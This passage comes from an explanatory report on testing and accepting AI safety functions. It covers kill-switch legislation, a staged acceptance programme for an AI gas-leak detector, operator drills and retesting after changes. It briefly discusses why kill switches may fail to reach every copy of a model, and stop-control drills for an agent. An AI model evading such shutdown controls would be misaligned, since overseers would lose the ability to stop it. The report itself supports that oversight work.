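| A separate AI Emergency Button Act | By mid-September | The Senate blocked an attempt to pass it quickly on 16 September |

None of them was law at that point. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

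Critics doubt that a kill switch would work as intended. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point argues that AI runs in data centres, laptops and phones, so someone would have to find every copy to shut it down. Her objection is strongest for downloaded models, because the developer no longer controls them. It is weaker for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, although even a developer can lose track of its own copies.

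Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, worries about disruption to businesses that depend on a model. A mistaken shutdown would be a spurious trip affecting thousands of organisations at once. That is a good reason to set clear conditions for using the switch and to test what happens to customers' work when a model becomes unavailable, but a less persuasive reason not to have a switch, since a developer may need to stop a dangerous model however much this disrupts its customers.

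Companies that use agents are also poorly prepared. Kiteworks, which sells security software and so has an interest in finding a problem, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals. It found that 79 per cent said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60 per cent it had forecast.

### Which rules set a numerical pass mark?

The table covers pass marks for detecting a hazard or completing a shutdown.

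| Document | Status in December 2026 | Numerical pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published guidance | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development | Not settled |
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition in force as a voluntary standard; third edition expected in early 2027 | A range of failure probabilities for each SIL |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | None; developers derive their own |
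| EASA's learning assurance | Proposal | None for all uses; applicants justify their own |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding, applies from 20 January 2027 | None |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | None; providers set thresholds before testing |
| CISA guidance | Voluntary | None; operators choose thresholds |
| Joint nuclear principles | Guidance | None |
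| California's recommendations | Proposal | None in the public summaries |
| Federal shutdown bills | Proposals | None reported |

Only IEC 61508 supplies numbers, and they become a pass mark only after someone decides which SIL the function needs. The ISO standard for swimming pools, with its 80 per cent detection rate, shows that a committee can set a pass mark for a learned system. The committee could do this because every pool faces much the same hazard and testers can use the same dummy. Gas leaks and AI agents vary much more, so the station's owner has to set the limits of 0.01 and 60 seconds and be ready to justify them.

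## What should an acceptance programme contain?

The programme below is a proposal that combines practices from process plants, reactors, launch ranges and hospitals. No existing standard prescribes it, and its figures for the compressor station are invented.

The programme uses the less demanding way to reach a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01. The station keeps its pressure-drop trip, and the detector must catch at least three-quarters of the 2 per cent of leaks that the trip misses.

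### Eight stages for the compressor station

Each stage is a hold point, and the owner fixes all the pass marks before the first test.

| Stage | Test | Trials | Pass mark | Witness | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification review | Compare every requirement with the hazard analysis | One full review | Each requirement has a measurable limit and a test; closing the valves removes the hazard | Senior assessor from outside the design team | Rewrite the specification |
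| Factory acceptance test (FAT) | Sealed recordings on the detector's own computer; cause-and-effect table | 124 leaks, each from a separate release; all 12 results in the table | At most two leaks missed; the rest reported within 12 seconds; every output correct | Owner | Correct the fault and use a fresh set of recordings |
| Installation and site acceptance test (SAT) | Real valves, each cause in turn, manual stop | All 12 results again; ten timed closures | Every result correct; each closure within 28 seconds | Owner's engineers and the assessor | Repair and repeat every test the repair could affect |
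| Fault injection | Dirty lens, frozen image, lost power, crashed computer and others | Ten faults, three times each | Leak handled in time, or a fault alarm within its limit, all 30 times | Assessor | Redesign and repeat all ten faults |
| Staged gas releases | Small releases at random places and times | 18 each in clear air, rain, fog and snow | At most one miss in each kind of weather; the rest reported within 22 seconds | Assessor, who chooses the places | Return to the FAT with a corrected version |
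| Shadow operation | Live pictures, with the detector disconnected from the valves | Seven stations for a year | At most one false trip in total | Owner, with the assessor checking the logs | Correct the fault and restart the count |
| Limited authority | Detector can close the valves, but conventional protection carries the safety claim | Six months, with one surprise release a month | Valves closed within 60 seconds every time | Shift manager and assessor | Return to shadow operation |
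| Full authority | Station relies on the detector for leaks too small for the pressure trip | A release at every proof test | Valves closed within 60 seconds | Technicians, with a yearly visit by the assessor | Return to limited authority |

The FAT allows two misses so that it rejects fewer good detectors. Finding 122 of 124 leaks and finding 59 of 59 both support a miss probability below 5 per cent. But a detector with a true miss rate of 1 per cent has an 87 per cent chance of passing the 124-leak test, compared with 55 per cent for the 59-leak test.

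The staged releases provide the main evidence for the PFD, because the small leaks that technicians can stage are also the ones the pressure trip misses. With one miss in 18 releases, the team can still claim with 95 per cent confidence that the detector catches at least three-quarters of such leaks in that weather. If the detector misses two releases at the same flange in different weather, the team should look for a repeatable fault, even though both misses are within the allowance.

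At four a day, the 72 releases take 18 working days. Technicians would stage the releases in clear air and rain before pipeline gas arrives. They cannot schedule fog or snow, so they would stage the releases in those conditions during shadow operation. The system cannot have full authority until all 72 are complete.

The station needs other protection in the meantime, because the pressure trip and valves alone would not meet the PFD limit. The owner could hire conventional gas sensors, place them around the compressors and connect them to the valves. The sensors would have to catch at least three-quarters of the leaks that the trip misses, and the owner can test them alongside the detector during the early releases. If they are cheap and reliable, the owner may keep them and use the detector only as extra protection.

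The shadow trial measures false trips. The station is allowed one a year and the pressure trip causes 0.3, so the detector may cause no more than 0.7. Seven site-years with at most one false trip would support that limit. An owner with a single station would need to run the trial for seven years or combine its results with those of other companies running the same version of the detector.

The six surprise releases under limited authority test whether the detector, valves and staff work together once the connection is live, but they are too few to show much about reliability.

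The same order of stages would suit the maintenance agent's monitor and stop control. Scripted harmful actions would replace the gas releases, and 299 stand-down drills would test the stop control. Under limited authority, the agent could prepare payments, but a person would have to release them.

### Testing the operators

The detector closes the valves without human approval, but operators still have to respond when it fails, decide when to reopen the valves after a trip, and stop the station if they notice a leak that the detector has missed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an emergency button offers little protection if the operator lacks the information, training, physical access or time to use it.

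| Question | Drill | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Do operators notice? | Disconnect the detector at night, while the crew is busy with another task | Someone acknowledges the alarm within two minutes and starts the bypass procedure |
| Do they believe it? | Stage a real release a few days after a simulated false trip | Crew measures the gas on site before anyone resets the valves |
| Will they overrule it? | A colleague reports a loud hiss while the detector shows no gas | Someone presses the manual stop within one minute |
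| Does the manual stop work without the AI? | Switch off the detector's computer and the logic solver, with the valves held open by a separate test supply, then press the button | Valves close within 27 seconds |
| Can they work without the AI? | Run a full shift with the detector off and the hired sensors on | Crew carries out every patrol and check on time |

The manual stop drill has a limit of 27 seconds instead of 28 because the signal doesn't pass through the logic solver. The drill needs the test supply because switching off the logic solver would normally close the valves before anyone pressed the button.

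With 0.9 spurious trips and 0.1 real leaks a year, only one closure in ten is due to gas. An operator who assumes that a trip is false will usually be right, but reopening the valves when the leak is real would feed it. CISA advises operators to understand how a system's false alarms compare with the number of real events, and to train staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses. The drill therefore tests whether the crew measures the gas rather than guessing.

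The last drill addresses CISA's warning that people who rely on AI can, over time, lose the skills they need to run equipment without it. A crew that passes in the first year may fail in the fifth, so the owner should repeat the drills every year and whenever new staff join.

If 20 operators each pass a drill once, the result supports only a failure probability below about 0.14. The calculation of the probability of failure on demand (PFD) therefore includes no risk reduction from operators noticing a leak.

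### What the acceptance record must fix

Acceptance applies to one configuration of the station. If the record contains only "leak detector, accepted in March", nobody can tell two years later whether the installed detector is the one that passed.

| Item | Entry for the station |
|---|---|
| Network | Version number and checksum |
| Computer | Model, operating system and software libraries |
| Cameras | Make, lens, internal software, position and direction |
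| Trigger rule | Score threshold, and 80 positive frames out of 100 |
| Operating domain | Day and night; measured limits for visibility, rain, snow and temperature |
| Known gaps | Places hidden by pipework, kinds of leak nobody could test, and the protection that covers each |
| Other protection | Pressure trip that misses no more than 2 per cent of leaks; valves with a proof test every four and a half months |
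| Evidence | All results, including failures and excluded trials |
| Decision | Names of those who signed, and the changes that would end acceptance |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one weight in the network almost certainly changes the code, so the detector's computer can recalculate it at every start and raise an alarm if it doesn't match the recorded code.

The list of known gaps is easy to leave out because it makes the system look worse. Without it, an engineer might later remove a gas sensor that seems unnecessary but covers the only area outside the cameras' view.

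To support the record, the purchase contract should bar the supplier from updating the network remotely without the owner's consent. CISA also recommends requiring suppliers to tell customers when they find signs that the AI can take inappropriate action. For example, if another station's detector misses a leak because of sunlight on wet concrete, every owner of that version needs to know.

### When acceptance lapses

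*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* includes changes to the workspace and to other software among the reasons for repeating tests. These may not look like changes to the detector, unlike a retrained network or a new camera. Painting the pipes can alter how they appear in infrared, and a new steam vent can fill part of a picture with something rare in the network's training data.

Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data. Counting misses reveals it late, since the count stays at zero until the detector fails. Technicians can spot drift earlier by staging the same release every month and recording how many of the 100 frames were positive. If that number falls from 96 to 93, 90 and then 87, the detector is still passing, but at that rate the number will drop below 80 in another three months. The releases have to take place in similar weather,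 because humidity alone may lower the number of positive frames.

A bypass removes protection immediately and for as long as it is left on. If it disables the whole safety function, less than four days of bypass a year accounts for the entire allowed PFD of 0.01. If it disables only the detector, the pressure trip still catches most leaks, but small leaks may get no response. The control room should therefore show every active bypass, and each one needs an expiry time.

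The owner also has to decide in advance which results would lead it to withdraw the detector's authority. For this station, they could be a missed release, a second false trip within 12 months, or a monthly count below 85. After any of these, the detector would return to limited authority and the hired gas sensors would be put back in place. The threshold for false trips would rarely affect a good detector, because one that averages a false trip every five years has about a 2 per cent chance of causing two or more in a given year.

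### Plant changes and medical changes

Process plants control modifications through management of change. The federal rule that requires the American pre-startup review also requires written procedures for changes to a process, its equipment or its operating procedures. Before making a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last and who must authorise it. Workers affected by the change must be told about it and trained before start-up.

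The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. This works well for a valve, but a retrained network could satisfy the same written specification as the old one and still miss leaks that the old one caught, because the specification doesn't describe every picture. The owner should therefore never treat a retrained network as a replacement in kind.

Medicine has developed a procedure for planned changes to AI. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer obtain that permission in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes its three parts:

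- a list of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods and pass marks for developing, testing and introducing each change
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes affect one another.

FDA's 2025 edition of the guidance has the same three parts. Suitable changes include retraining on new data and accepting images from another make of imaging device, and the station is likely to need equivalents of both.

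FDA illustrates the procedure with an imaginary monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its detection rate for real emergencies must stay within a fixed margin of the original's. If it meets both conditions, the manufacturer may install it without a new application. In another version of the example, retraining also enables the monitor to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this ability under the plan, because the plan includes no agreed test for it.

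The FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as the latest one. Otherwise, small losses can accumulate. If each update is allowed to lose 2 percentage points of detection from the previous version, five updates could lose 10 points without any of them failing. Applying the same limit to the comparison with the original keeps the total loss to 2 points.

If a change fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, FDA says the manufacturer should record the failure and not make the change. The manufacturer may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. This exception is reasonable if, for example, a loose cable caused the failure, but a supplier could also use it to explain away a bad result. Someone independent of the supplier should therefore approve any repeat.

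The two approaches suit different changes. Management of change covers any change at a plant, including unexpected ones, but the people who judge the results may already have paid for the new equipment. A predetermined plan sets the pass marks before anyone has a stake in a new network passing, but it covers only the changes it lists. The station could use a predetermined plan, signed by the outside assessor at acceptance, for retraining and new cameras, and management of change for everything else.

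### How much to retest

After a change, a simple rule would be to repeat every test whose result it could alter. If nobody can show that an old result still holds, the owner should assume that it doesn't. A change to the hazard, the safe state, the operating domain or the detector's authority alters the specification, so it requires repeating the whole programme.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Protection in the meantime |
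|---|---|---|
| Isolation valve replaced with the same model | Closing time, leakage and one release from end to end | Station stays shut down |
| Trigger threshold changed | Fresh sealed recordings and stored film | Old threshold stays in use |
| Network retrained for the same cameras and leaks | Fresh sealed recordings, stored film, 18 releases in mixed weather, one month of shadow operation | Old version stays in charge |
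| Different model of camera | FAT with film from the new camera, SAT, fault injection, all 72 releases, shadow operation, limited authority | Old camera or hired gas sensors |
| New compressor beside the existing ones | Specification review, pressure-trip calculations, SAT, releases around the new machine, shadow operation | Hired gas sensors |
| Wider operating domain, or pressure trip removed | Whole programme, with 998 separate leaks if the trip goes | Existing arrangement stays |
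| Bypass found on | Search for other bypasses, then one release from end to end | Station stays shut down, or hired gas sensors |

If the owner keeps all the film from the shadow trial, engineers can run it through a retrained version and count the false trips without waiting another year. The supplier must not train on this film. An infrared camera of the kind described earlier, using two bytes for each pixel, produces about 200 terabytes of uncompressed film a year, so the owner would probably have to compress it and check that compression doesn't affect the results. The film also shows only past conditions, so the table still requires a month of shadow operation.

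Engineers can also use the fresh recordings to compare the old and new versions directly. They run the same 124 leaks through both and look for any that only the old version detects. If there are none, the new version's miss probability is at most about 2.4 percentage points higher than the old one's, at 95 per cent confidence. As in the FDA's procedure, this comparison has to include the version that originally passed, not just the latest one.

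*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly distinguishes minor changes, which need targeted tests, from changes that affect physical authority, exposure to hazards or core behaviour, which need a renewed evaluation. Retraining is hard to classify. A supplier could call it minor because the design hasn't changed, but every weight in the network may be different. The table allows a partial retest after retraining only because the comparison uses fresh leaks and the old version stays in control until the new one passes.

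### Is the programme worth its cost and delay?

The programme takes at least 18 months, mostly for shadow operation and limited authority. Supporters of a shorter programme can argue that delay leaves stations less safe as well as costing money. Across 100 stations there would be about ten leaks a year, and the pressure trips would miss 0.2 leaks a year. A detector that catches three-quarters of the missed leaks would stop an extra 0.15 a year, or roughly one every seven years. Expensive retesting may also discourage owners from installing a corrected network, so they keep using an old version with faults they already know about.

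Those who favour the full programme can reply that the stations keep operating on conventional protection during the trials, and that the hired sensors can catch many of the small leaks. Some of the most useful tests are also the quickest, such as pressing an emergency stop button to check that it is connected, which the one at Buncefield was not.

A shorter programme is easier to justify where no interim protection is available. Even then, the owner could connect the detector early as an additional way to close the valves, since it would not stop the pressure trip from acting. The main drawback would be false closures, so the decision depends on how much harm they do.

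### How much harm do spurious trips do?

One view is that an owner should tolerate many spurious trips to avoid missing one leak. An unstopped gas leak can kill people, whereas a wrong closure leaves the station in its safe state and loses some production. Lowering the threshold is therefore worth the extra interruptions if it would catch a few more leaks.

The opposing view is that a shutdown also creates risks. Closing the valves may cut the gas supply to a power station, and the crew then has to restart the compressors, often with overrides on. Suppose one restart in 1,000 leads to a serious accident. At 0.9 spurious trips a year, restarts would cause 0.0009 accidents a year, almost as many as the 0.001 unstopped leaks the specification allows. At ten spurious trips a year, restarts would cause 0.01 accidents a year, ten times the number of unstopped leaks allowed. CISA also warns that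 false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error.

The second argument is persuasive for a compressor station, though the figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption. The owner can look for a better estimate in records of earlier restarts. A much looser limit on spurious trips makes sense where stopping is harmless, as when the system pauses a program that sorts documents.

### Who should run the tests?

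The supplier is technically best placed to run the acceptance tests because its engineers know how the network was built, have the test equipment and can correct a fault the same day. But they also choose what to test, and the company is paid only if the detector passes.

The operating company knows the site, including its weather and the areas that are hard to monitor, and its staff are at risk if the detector fails. But it also has a start date to meet and may employ nobody who understands neural networks.

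An outside body doesn't profit from an early start and can compare detectors from several suppliers. However, specialists are scarce, and an assessor who visits for a week may overlook things that the operators see every day. If the supplier or owner pays the assessor, the assessor is also under pressure to stay on good terms with them.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that independent evaluation matters most when developers select the scenarios or interpret unclear results. This suggests dividing the work. The supplier can run the factory acceptance test and the operating company can run the site tests, while the outside assessor keeps the sealed recordings, chooses where gas is released and rules on disputed results. Bias would do the most damage in the assessor's tasks, and they take much less time than repeating every test.

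### Should better than present practice be enough?

Some stations may have no automatic protection against small leaks and rely on operators watching screens. Rejecting a detector there because it falls short of the conventional standard could leave people in more danger, since on the earlier figures operators miss one leak in ten and the detector misses one in 50. With ten leaks a year across 100 stations, the operators would miss one a year and the detector one every five years. Delaying the detector for five years to improve it would therefore mean about four extra unstopped leaks.

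Defenders of the standard reply that its limit comes from the risk people are willing to accept, and that poor present practice is no reason to raise it. The comparison between the detector and the operators may also be wrong. Few owners have measured how many leaks their operators miss, and the detector's figure comes from tests that may be easier than real operating conditions. Once the detector is in place, managers may cut patrols and operators may pay less attention to their screens, so the station would lose some of its existing protection. Suppliers might also have little reason to meet the full standard if they could already sell a weaker product.

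Much of this disagreement disappears if the detector is added to present practice without replacing any of it. If the operators and the detector failed independently, together they would miss one leak in 500. The real figure would be worse, because both would struggle with faint leaks, but the station would become less safe than before only if the operators' performance fell a long way. On these terms, an owner could reasonably allow a detector that fell below the standard, provided it passed the tests for spurious trips and could not block any other shutdown path. The acceptance record should then claim no PFD for the detector, require the patrols to continue and set an expiry date for the permission.

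The case for an exception is much weaker if the owner wants to use the detector to justify removing patrols, gas sensors or the pressure trip. The detector would no longer add to existing protection, and people would depend on it in the way the conventional standard is meant to govern.
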